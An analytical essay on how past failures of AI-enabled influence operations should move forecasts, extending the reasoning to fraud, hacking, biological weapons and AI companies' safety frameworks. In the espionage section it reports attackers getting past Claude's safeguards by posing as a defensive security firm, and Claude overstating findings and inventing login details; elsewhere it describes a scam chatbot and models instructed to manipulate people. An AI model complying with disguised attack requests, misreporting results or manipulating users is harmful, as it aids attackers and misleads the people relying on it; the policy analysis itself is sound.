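How far past failures should move a forecast depends mainly on the effective number of cases and the success rate expected if the claim is true. Ten failures at an expected success rate of 10% have nearly the same effect as twenty at 5%. The expected rate depends partly on what the claim means. Suppose someone starts out 20% confident that influence operations can shift elections. Ten effective failures should lower that confidence to about 3% if the claim means that one attempt in five succeeds, but only to about 18% if it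 means one in a hundred. The record is therefore strong evidence against the boldest warnings and almost none against the modest ones, which may be why people who accept the same facts about past operations still disagree.

The correction for selection is the least certain of the corrections that produce the effective number, and it has the widest range. If successes are a quarter as likely as failures to become public, the 20 relevant cases count as 5 and the forecast is about 17%. If they are equally likely, the forecast is 9%. If successes are twice as likely, the 20 cases count as about 40, and the forecast is back at 4%.

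The right ratio depends on the method, and is probably above one for networks of fake accounts and below one for secret payments to established influencers. A forecaster who uses the same ratio for both will underestimate how much the failures of fake accounts reveal and overestimate how much they reveal about paid influencers.

A government also needs to forecast the chance that at least one operation will succeed, which differs from the probability that the claim is true. Suppose operators make 20 relevant attempts over the next few years. The chance of at least one success is 64% if the claim is true and about 10% if it is false, since each attempt would still have a 0.5% chance of success. With the prior of 20% for the claim, the overall chance of at least one success is about 20%. It falls to 17% after ten effective failures and to 12% after forty, even though forty failures cut the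 probability of the claim by four-fifths.

### How high a success rate the failures still allow

Another way to read a run of failures avoids priors and asks which success rates the run excludes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%, and treat higher rates as excluded:

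(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 7%

After 40 independent failures, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. After 10 it could be as high as 26%, and after 5 as high as 45%. The claim in the example was based on a rate of 5%, which even 40 failures do not exclude, because a run of 40 failures would happen about 13% of the time at that rate.

Doctors face the same problem when an operation has not yet killed a patient. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember a shortcut that the statistician James Hanley had described in 1983. After *n* patients without a complication, the upper limit of the complication rate is about 3/*n*, as long as *n* is above 30. A surgeon who has done 40 operations without a complication can therefore exclude rates above 7.5%, but can't conclude that the operation is safe.

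The limit is the highest success rate that the data have not excluded, and people who treat it as the likely rate make bad comparisons. Suppose an election agency has seen 200 failures of an older kind of influence operation and 10 of a new, AI-enabled kind. The upper limits are 1.5% and 26%, so the new kind looks 17 times as dangerous, although neither has ever succeeded. The whole difference comes from the number of cases. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the shortcut to compare risks, and adds that multiplying several such limits together, for example one for each step of an attack, compounds the pessimism.

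*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when an event has not yet occurred, a forecaster should put existing knowledge into the prior instead of assuming ignorance. It notes that different priors meant to represent ignorance can lead to conflicting recommendations. The table below gives the average estimated success rate after a run of failures, using two standard ignorance priors and one equivalent to having seen one success in 100 earlier attempts.

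| Starting point | After 10 failures | After 40 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| Jeffreys prior, which favours very low and very high rates | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| One success in 100 earlier attempts | 0.9% | 0.7% |

With ten cases, one supposedly neutral starting point gives an estimate nearly twice as high as another. But forecasters of influence operations already have relevant knowledge, because campaigns have long tried to change votes and researchers have measured how rarely they succeed. A starting point that ignores this evidence overstates the danger, even if it is described as cautious.

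### Giving old cases less weight

Every calculation so far has treated a failure from 2024 like one from 2026. Operators have since learned, and their tools have improved, so an old failure may reveal less about the next attempt. A simple way to allow for this is a half-life, the time after which a case counts for half as much:

weight = (1/2)^(age / half-life)

Suppose that 4 of the 10 effective cases are two years old, 4 are one year old and 2 are new. With a half-life of one year, their weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so together they count as 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 cases. The forecast is therefore about 17% instead of 14%.

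With a half-life of six months, the ten cases count as about three and the forecast is 18%. With a half-life of two years, they count as about seven and the forecast is 15%. The choice of half-life therefore changes the forecast by only three or four percentage points. It would matter more for someone who began with all 40 cases at full weight, because discounting would remove more evidence.

An old failure becomes irrelevant when its limiting factor changes. A half-life only approximates this, because it assumes that all cases go out of date smoothly and at the same speed. A campaign that failed for lack of an audience, like the one against Sanae Takaichi, should keep most of its weight while audiences remain hard to build. A campaign that readers laughed at because of its broken English should lose nearly all its weight once operators can get fluent English for free. Ideally, the forecaster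 sets the weight by the limiting factor and uses age only where that factor is unknown.

The same half-life has to apply to successes. If failures from 2024 are too old to inform a forecast, so are the audiences the Internet Research Agency reached in 2016.

### When every failure has an excuse

Each correction above is reasonable, but together they let a forecaster dismiss any failure. An operation that found no audience can be dismissed as clumsy, one that platforms removed as a censored case, and one that ran for a year without visible effect as too hard to measure. If the forecaster gives every failure a weight of zero, the likelihood ratio is always one and the forecast stays at 20% however many operations fail.

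Probability theory offers a test for this. Before the results of ten effective cases arrive, a forecaster with the numbers in the example should expect at least one success with a probability of about 12%. If one comes, the forecast should rise to about 67%. If none comes, it should fall to about 14%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal the forecast the person started with:

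0.12 × 67% + 0.88 × 14% ≈ 20%

A forecaster who would raise an estimate after seeing a success must lower it after seeing none. The drop can be small if a success was unlikely to show up anyway, but it cannot be zero.

A clear success should move the forecast much more than a failure does. It is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by 10, and it takes about 50 failures to cancel that. Whether the first round of Romania's 2024 election counts as a success for a covert, AI-enabled campaign is disputed, and the answer would affect the forecast more than the difference between 30 failures and 60.

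Reports of success are also sometimes wrong, since losing parties have a reason to blame foreigners. Suppose people mistakenly call 1% of failed operations successes. A reported success is then only about four times as likely if the claim being forecast is true than if it is false, and it raises the forecast from 20% to about 50% instead of 71%. A forecaster should examine a reported success at least as carefully as a failure.

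The remedy for both kinds of bias is to decide what a result will mean before seeing it. One person can record what an operation was trying to do, how long it ran and whether anyone could have measured its effect, and set its weight from that alone. Someone else can then look up how it turned out. The forecaster also writes down what would change the estimate. In the example, the forecaster might write that 15 more full tests without a success by the end of 2028 will lower the forecast from 14% to about 7%.

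People who think the threat is overrated need to make the same commitment. Otherwise, they can answer every widely seen fake by saying that views are not persuasion, every persuasive one by saying that opinions are not votes, and every close result by saying that something else decided it. All three statements are true, but someone ready to use all three would never have to revise their forecast. A sceptic might say in advance that a well-measured shift of one point would be enough to raise their estimate, or that two Category Five operations in a single national campaign would at least double it.

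Such commitments need a baseline. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) brought together sixteen investigators and researchers to discuss how to measure the changes that generative AI causes. Two of the four basic questions they identified were which methods can reliably detect AI-generated content and what baseline researchers should compare any change with. If nobody has agreed on the normal level of false stories in an election campaign, both sides can read next year's level as confirming what they already believed.

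### Lucky escapes

People are also bad at interpreting near misses, which Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley define as events that had a real chance of ending badly but did not, largely because of luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They gave the manager with the near miss about the same ratings as the successful one, and rated the manager who failed differently from both.

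In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this probably wasn't ordinary learning, because participants felt safer without necessarily lowering the probability they gave to the bad outcome. A narrow escape might be a good reason to lower that probability.

Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes a later study by the same researchers with Matthew Cronin, in which people who had escaped a flood by luck bought less flood insurance than others, and some bought none. Specialists in risk and natural disasters behaved the same way as the general public. People who had escaped a hurricane by chance were also less willing to evacuate before the next one. The explanation in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) was that escaping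 without visible damage made people more optimistic in general.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, reads this research less hopefully in *Interpreting Near Misses*, arguing that a reminder of how close the disaster came only brings people back to the caution they would have had without any near miss.

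Real behaviour does not always match the experiments. In *Close encounters*, Dillon recounts a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached the same year, the unnecessary evacuation had little influence on people's decisions about whether to leave.

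Sandman also explains when it is rational to take comfort from a near miss. If a safety engineer knows that one in fifty small leaks leads to an explosion, more leaks mean more danger. If nobody knows the proportion, every leak that ends harmlessly is evidence that the proportion is low. Forecasters of influence operations don't know the equivalent proportion, so they can justifiably take some reassurance from past failures. They should be wary of the reassurance seen in the experiments, which people felt without having changed any estimate.

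Most exposed operations came nowhere near succeeding. A video with four views, for example, was never close to changing anything. A few operations came closer, and a forecaster should count them separately. The next table therefore divides the outcomes of an attempt into more categories than the first calculation did, again with illustrative numbers.

| Result of the attempt | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
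|---|---|---|---|
| Found almost no audience | 85% | 96.5% | 0.88 |
| Reached a large audience but moved the margin by less than a point | 10% | 3% | 3.3 |
| Moved the margin by a point or more | 5% | 0.5% | 10 |

An operation that reached a large audience but failed to shift the election still raises the forecast from 20% to about 45%. It outweighs nine operations that nobody saw. Operations with large audiences are also more likely to become public, so a forecaster should correct for this selection effect before counting them. The fake video of James Talarico probably belongs in the middle row, though it concerned one state's Senate race. Storm-1516 could not control how close that race was or how quickly X suspended the account.

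Companies that defend against influence operations have a reason to credit their own defences when those operations fail. After the 2024 elections, Meta wrote that its existing policies "proved sufficient" to reduce the risk from generative AI (The Washington Times, 2024). It added that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Meta may be right that its defences worked. But the year would have looked much the same if few capable operators had tried, and the 1% figure counts only content that fact-checkers chose to rate and recognised as AI-generated.

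### Questions that can be scored

A forecast can change confidence in a forecaster only if someone can later check whether it came true. Forecasting platforms, where many people estimate the probability of a defined event, have asked several such questions about AI and influence operations. A common way to score the answers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

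One of the better questions, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any of Meta's 2023 threat disruption reports indicate…*, asked whether the reports would indicate that someone may have used a large language model to carry out an influence operation. The criteria specified the web page to check and the documents that counted, and excluded malware that only posed as a language model. The crowd's final forecast was 16%, and the answer was no, which gives a Brier score of 0.03.

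A weaker question, from a play-money prediction market, was *Will there be a major deepfake scandal in the 2024 US presidential campaign?* To count, a deepfake had to reach at least 100,000 voters and leave "many people" believing it after a conclusive debunking, according to mainstream news media. The first condition is a numerical threshold. One trader compared it with the fake phone calls in Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, which reached up to 25,000 voters. The second condition has no number, so one judge could accept a handful of interviews with believers while another demanded a national poll. At one point traders put the probability at 26%, but it is unclear what outcome they were estimating.

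Another draft question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Based on Meta's 2024 threat disruption reports, from where will the majority…* (2024), asked which country would account for most AI influence operations aimed at the American presidential election. The answer depended on whether Meta reported that a clear majority came from one place. If Meta did not, several answers could be correct, or the organisers would cancel the question. Cancelling is fair when nobody has measured the outcome, but a good question makes cancellation unlikely.

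A precise question can still measure the wrong thing. In 2023, Metaculus asked whether a politician in a G20 country would, before 2025, blame a deepfake for losing a major election (*Will a politician claim they lost a major election due to a…*). The crowd gave this a 1% chance, and it did not happen. That result is not evidence about whether deepfakes affect elections, because politicians can blame a deepfake that changed nothing or lose because of one without realising it.

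Questions that depend on what a company publishes have a similar weakness. *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"…* (Metaculus, 2023) concerned attempts to influence the 2024 American presidential election. The crowd put the probability at 66%, and the question resolved no, giving the forecast a poor Brier score of 0.44. In August 2024, the Inquirer's *Meta fends off AI-aided deception as US election nears* reported that Meta had found Russian campaigns using generative AI, without much success. The resolution presumably depended on whether those campaigns targeted the presidential race, so a forecaster could have been right about the Russian campaigns and still scored badly because of how Meta described them.

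A question for the next presidential election could avoid most of these faults by borrowing the method that Warren and colleagues used to track Storm-1516's stories about Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

| Part | What the question specifies |
|---|---|
| Aim | Getting voters to talk about an invented accusation against a presidential nominee |
| Who | A covert operation that a named investigator says used AI to produce or spread the story |
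| Measure | Share of all public posts on X naming the nominee that contain the story's keywords |
| Threshold | At least 1% over any seven days |
| Date | Stories released between September 1 and November 7, 2028, judged on analyses published by June 30, 2029 |
| Judge | Clemson University's researchers or Graphika, with the question cancelled if neither publishes the figures |
| Early indicators | By the end of 2027, an AI-enabled operation in a national campaign reaches Category Four or higher, or researchers find leading chatbots repeating a planted story about a candidate |

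The threshold is lower than the average of nearly 8% that Storm-1516's stories reached, because a presidential nominee attracts far more posts than Zelenskyy did, so a story needs many more posts to reach the same share. The early indicators let the forecaster revise the estimate a year before the outcome is known. People who disagree about the final forecast may find that they also disagree about the indicators, and they can settle that disagreement sooner.

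This question is about conversation, while the claim in the worked example is about votes. A forecaster can connect them by stating in advance how likely a yes would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose a yes has a 60% chance if AI-enabled operations can shift national elections and a 25% chance if they cannot. Starting from the 14% forecast that remained after ten effective failures, the forecaster should put the probability of a yes at about 30%. A yes would raise the forecast for the claim to about 27%, and a no would lower it to about 8%.

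## Applying the lesson to AI-enabled hacking, fraud and biological weapons

The worked forecasts so far concern elections, but forecasters often have to judge other kinds of AI misuse too. An official who has watched AI propaganda fail for three years may conclude that warnings about AI-enabled hacking and biological weapons are just as overblown. That conclusion applies evidence about one threat model to another. A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and what stands in the way. The less two threat models have in common, the less we can learn about one from failures in the other.

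Five questions help to establish how much they have in common:

- Does the same step hold the attackers back?
- Do attackers find out quickly whether an attempt worked?
- Does the harm build up gradually or arrive in a single event?
- Can anyone undo it?
- Can outsiders tell when an attack has succeeded?

If attackers in two fields are held back by different steps, AI may remove the obstacle in one field but not in the other. Past failures become outdated sooner where quick feedback helps attackers improve. When harm builds up gradually, small losses give warning of larger ones, but sudden harm may follow years in which nothing happened. If the harm can't be undone, a forecaster who was too relaxed can't correct the mistake afterwards. A long list of failures is also weak evidence if successes stay hidden.

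The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for companies that build the most advanced AI models, uses a similar list. It treats a risk as more serious if the risk can outpace defences, if it is hard to reverse, or if a few people can do disproportionate damage.

| | Influence operations | Fraud | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual limiting factor | Finding an audience | Finding people who will pay, though scammers can buy advertisements with their takings | Skill and time to break into defended systems | Expertise, materials and laboratory work |
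| Feedback to the attacker | Quick on views, almost none on votes | Quick, because money arrives or it does not | Quick, because a break-in works or it does not | Slow and rare |
| How harm arrives | Gradually, though a few votes can tip a close election | Victim by victim | Through many small breaches or one very damaging one | Possibly in one event |
| Can anyone undo it? | Partly, but few countries rerun elections | Victims seldom get their money back | Owners can restore systems but not the secrecy of stolen files | No |
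| Can outsiders see success? | Large audiences yes, changed votes no | Partly, because many victims stay silent | Extortion yes, espionage often not | A large attack yes, but failed attempts often stay secret |

A forecaster can turn these answers into a rough discount. Suppose someone gives a prior of 20% to the claim that AI will double a country's losses to fraud within five years. They also think there is a one-in-five chance that whatever made influence operations fail holds fraud back too. The ten effective failures in the election example had a likelihood ratio of 0.63. Carried over to fraud, the ratio is roughly

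0.2 × 0.63 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 0.93

The forecast then falls only from 20% to about 19%. If the forecaster were certain that the two shared a limit, it would fall to 14%.

### A scam that counted its income

Of the three threats, fraud seems most similar to influence operations, since both use invented people, social media accounts and fluent machine-written text. In the February 2026 publication that described the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, OpenAI also described a scam that it named Date Bait. The scammers, who very likely worked in Cambodia, bought social media advertisements for an invented dating and escort service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram.

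Human workers used ChatGPT and automated messages to keep each man talking. A "mentor" then pressed him to pay for a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last. Finally, the scammers invented fees to extract one large payment, which they called the "kill", and blocked him once he had paid all he could.

Nearly every step produced a number that the scammers could use. They could presumably tell which advertisements worked from tracking codes in the links to Telegram. ChatGPT wrote daily reports listing each target, the workers assigned to him and an estimated "kill" value. The scammers also tracked the performance of the departments that found targets, received them and supervised staff.

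Feedback like this lets scammers learn from relatively few people. Suppose 2% of the men who click on one advertisement eventually pay, compared with 4% for another. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the scammers need about 1,140 clicks on each advertisement to detect the difference. A propagandist trying to detect a half-point shift in votes would need more than a hundred times as many people and would have to find out how they voted.

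The scale of Date Bait is less certain than its methods. OpenAI thought it was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and the scammers' own messages suggested an income of thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify those figures, and a "kill" value is the amount the scammers aimed to take, which may differ from what they received. Workers may also have inflated their reports, as the operators of Dark Clark did, although a supervisor can check a report against a bank account.

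The figures are at least consistent. An income of $3,000 a day from 300 victims a month would mean about $300 from each victim. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, or about $1,200 (OpenAI converted this to $12,000, apparently adding a zero by mistake). A scam that starts with small payments and ends with a demand of that size could plausibly average $300 per victim.

Two features of fraud weaken any comparison with failed propaganda. A scammer profits from the first victim, while a propaganda campaign that changes 100 votes has usually achieved nothing. Fraud also does harm while it is under way, so a scammer whom OpenAI bans after a month has already taken money, whereas the effect of a propaganda campaign stopped at that point is often unknown.

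Date Bait is only weak evidence that AI increases fraud, because romance scams are much older than AI. OpenAI considered the targeted advertisements a key reason for the scam's reach, so distribution mattered here as it did for propaganda. Unlike propagandists, however, scammers can use each victim's payment to buy more advertisements. AI may have helped mainly by letting Chinese-speaking supervisors manage Indonesian-speaking staff and letting the operation hold many conversations at once.

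Outsiders also have other ways to learn about fraud. OpenAI's publication describes a second scam, False Witness, in which people posing as lawyers offered to recover money that their targets had lost to scammers. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had issued public warnings. Those warnings don't establish how much money the scam took, but they don't depend on the scammers' own claims.

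Laboratory evidence also suggests caution about using the results of political influence operations to predict fraud. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told AI models to manipulate people's choices, including simulated investments and preferences between dietary supplements. The models did worst on health, and success in one subject did not predict success in another. A failure to change votes may therefore be a poor guide to whether AI can talk people out of their savings.

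### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group it labelled GTG-1002 and linked to the Chinese state. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some attempts succeeded before Anthropic banned the accounts. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the attackers got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security company doing defensive testing, and that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

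Anthropic reported that Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A reader could file the campaign under failures, since Anthropic caught the attackers, most of the targets apparently kept them out, and the AI was unreliable. But spies don't need most of their attempts to work. If each of 30 targets had a 10% chance of falling, the chance of getting into at least one would be

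1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

An influence operation with the same success rate per post might still reach almost nobody. The invented login details also hindered the attackers much less than a similar error would hinder propagandists. An attacker can try a password and learn within seconds that it is wrong, but a propagandist whose AI falsely reports that a message persuaded voters may never find out.

### How quickly the hacking evidence went out of date

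Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than seven months after it noticed the campaign. The company considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. This programme, Project Glasswing, offers a way to check whether earlier models' failures were a good guide to what later models could do.

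Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a vulnerability, or flaw in software, from developing an exploit, which turns a known flaw into a way of breaking in. An attacker needs both skills. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit development, into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

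Some people had doubted the jump, partly because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because some of the tests had become so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. The gap became clear on newer, harder tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated computer networks that take a long series of steps to break into. On one of them, Cooling Tower, every earlier model had failed all ten attempts, but Mythos Preview succeeded in three out of ten. Ten failures were consistent with a true success rate of up to 26% for each earlier model, and they placed no limit on the success rate of a model that did not yet exist. A forecaster who had followed the rising trend in scores instead of counting failed attacks would have been closer to the truth, but would still have predicted the success about seven months late.

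The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was more in judging which ones were serious and raising fewer false alarms.

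Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can build a working exploit, which confirms that the flaw is real. Claude's invented results limited the attackers in the 2025 campaign, and a model's ability to check its own findings probably weakened that limit within a year. A failure caused by the model's own errors should therefore become weaker evidence about future threats much faster than one caused by the lack of an audience.

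Higher scores on hacking tests do not show how much damage attackers will do. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a clear improvement on simulated attacks, but the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The absence of a catastrophe after April 2026 is also weak evidence about the potential damage, because Anthropic had restricted access to the model and defenders were using it to fix security flaws.

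People can also wrongly apply evidence about hacking to persuasion. Busuioc (2026), in *AI in State-Directed Influence*, cites the espionage campaign, along with deepfakes and AI agents, as evidence that AI can scale up both technical attacks and the manipulation of opinion. But Busuioc also calls distribution the critical bottleneck for influence operations, and Claude's success in breaking into computers does not remove that bottleneck.

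Hackers can supply propagandists with material. Journalists covered the emails that Russian hackers stole from the Democratic Party in 2016 because the emails were real. A government that can break into more computers may obtain more documents that newspapers want to print, and would then not need its own audience. Forecasts of influence operations should therefore account for progress in hacking, even though we can learn little about hacking from failed influence operations.

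### Aum Shinrikyo's failures and its later attacks

Biological weapons differ from the other threats on almost every question in the table. The best-known historical case shows the danger of drawing broad conclusions from failures. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and plenty of money. Between 1990 and 1993, it tried several times to attack people in and around Tokyo with biological agents. As far as investigators could later establish, nobody became ill.

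The group was also developing chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police at first suspected a local resident whose wife was among those poisoned. On March 20, 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

Someone who knew about the failures in 1993 could have correctly predicted that the group would not manage a biological attack, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that it was too incompetent to commit mass murder. The failures were evidence about one method, and the group had another way to kill. A forecaster therefore has to name the aim, because an operator who fails with one method can achieve the same aim with another without getting any better at the first.

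In practice, nobody outside the group could have made either forecast from its failures, because hardly anyone knew about them until after the arrests of 1995. With propaganda, the fear is that successes stay hidden. A large, successful biological attack would be hard to miss, but an attempt that harms nobody may leave no trace. The public record therefore omits many failures, so the success rate among known attempts will tend to be higher than the true rate. It may also hide how many groups are trying.

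The absence of successful attacks is also weak evidence of low risk because attempts are rare. As an illustration, if five groups try to cause a mass-casualty attack in a decade, and each has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people, the chance that none succeeds is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If AI triples each group's chance to 3%, the chance that none succeeds is still about 86%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.90, so a forecaster who gave even odds that AI had tripled the risk would lower that probability only to about 47% after ten years without a successful attack. If AI had tripled the risk, expected deaths per decade would have risen from 5,000 to 15,000.

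Failed influence operations add almost nothing to estimates of the risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, but the method of looking for the limiting factor does carry over. AI companies that worry about these weapons ask whether a model would give people expertise they lack, and sceptics answer that advice is no substitute for materials and practical skill. Their argument resembles the one about propaganda, where making text easier to produce did not bring an audience. But that result is not evidence about whether a novice with an AI adviser could do laboratory work. Researchers can test that directly, and companies need the answer before anyone succeeds in making a weapon.

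### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model acquires them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act on their own. A model would reach the highest risk level for persuasion if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest.

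OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025. Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new (it did not exist without the AI), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The update kept hacking and biological and chemical weapons on the list, and added AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse.

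The announcement did not cite failed influence operations as a reason, but they bear on some of the criteria.

| OpenAI's criterion | What failed influence operations add |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Little, since experiments had already found that AI can change minds in conversation |
| Measurable | Support for OpenAI, because researchers can rarely measure an operation's effect on votes |
| Severe | Some evidence against large effects from mass posting, but little about long conversations |
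| Net new | Some support, because most exposed operations used methods older than AI |
| Instantaneous or impossible to remedy | Nothing, because this depends on the kind of harm and not on how often attackers succeed |

Measurability is the hardest criterion to defend. It makes practical sense, because a company cannot set a sensible threshold for something it cannot measure. But it also removes a risk from the list because nobody knows its size, which is a poor reason to think the risk is small. By contrast, companies that sign the European code accept a precautionary principle, which applies particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

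In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected that OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion as a risk and did not include it among the categories it was still researching. He also argued that defenses should not be limited to dangers that someone can describe in detail in advance. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune in 2025 that OpenAI appeared to be moving persuasion out of its core risks and treating it more as a matter for society and regulators.

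OpenAI has since brought the subject back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists the same four systemic risks as the European code, including harmful manipulation, which covers influence operations and election interference. OpenAI defines three levels of danger for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, but none for manipulation, where it describes its approach as exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release will often work better against such risks than testing a model beforehand.

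The record of failed operations supports the argument for monitoring influence operations after a model's release better than it supports the decision to stop tracking persuasion. No pre-release test of a model could have predicted which Fish Food tweets would find an audience, because that probably depended on the accounts that posted them. Monitoring can also suit a harm that builds slowly, since a company has time to notice an operation and stop it.

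However, monitoring has a large gap because it misses operators who run other companies' models, as the programme behind the campaign against Takaichi claimed to do. Tests before release also can't keep a propagandist from using another company's model, but they would at least give warning if models in general were becoming much more persuasive.

OpenAI's description of severe harm also fits sudden disasters better than gradual harms. Its example is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. One biological attack could exceed that threshold, but a thousand scams that took $2 million each would cost victims $2 billion without any one of them coming close. A company can reasonably reserve its strictest safeguards for sudden disasters, but it should not assume that gradual harms are small because they are missing from its list.

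### Google DeepMind's threshold and the European code

Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations over the course of conversations, enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. They presented the threshold as putting the company's research on manipulation into practice.

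Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold for manipulation but calls it exploratory. It recommends the same level of security against model theft for manipulation as for biological weapons and hacking, but for different reasons. For biological and similar weapons, Google DeepMind cites the difficulty of building defences. For manipulation, it argues that harm arrives more slowly and society can defend itself, so stricter security is not worth the extra cost.

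Those reasons address the questions about speed and reversibility, and they hold up fairly well for most influence operations. In the experiment that compared AI with canvassers and elite debaters, for example, most of the AI's persuasive effect had faded by a follow-up months later. But the argument is weaker just before a vote. A false accusation released in the last two days of a campaign leaves society little time to respond, and a country cannot easily reverse the election of a president.

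The failed operations on the public record provide little evidence about Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns conversations between a person and a model. Most exposed operations posted comments, articles or videos, and few are known to have held long conversations with their targets. Experiments are more relevant because they found that open conversations changed opinions substantially, but researchers had paid people to take part. Both findings are consistent with setting a threshold for the ability to change opinions in conversation while doubting whether attackers can get people to talk.

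The European code defines harmful manipulation more broadly, as the use of persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. An operation aimed at a few officials therefore counts, even if the public never hears of it. The code is voluntary, but it applies to any company that signs it and is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models, including their duty to address large-scale manipulation, since August 2, 2026.

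The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a network of pro-democracy organisations, welcomed the code's mention of democratic processes but found the wording too abstract. It wanted the code to name specific threats, such as synthetic phone calls that discourage people from voting. The record of failed operations supports this approach. A company can ask whether a model would help someone run a persuasive phone campaign in the week before a vote, and what would limit that campaign, but it can't test a model against "manipulation" in general.

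CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at a July 17 meeting, the EU's AI Office discussed using real-world information about models to complement pre-release tests. If companies do this, exposed operations will enter their official risk assessments. A company would then understate the risk to the regulator if it recorded every account it banned in the first week as a failed attempt, and overstate it if it left out campaigns that never found an audience.
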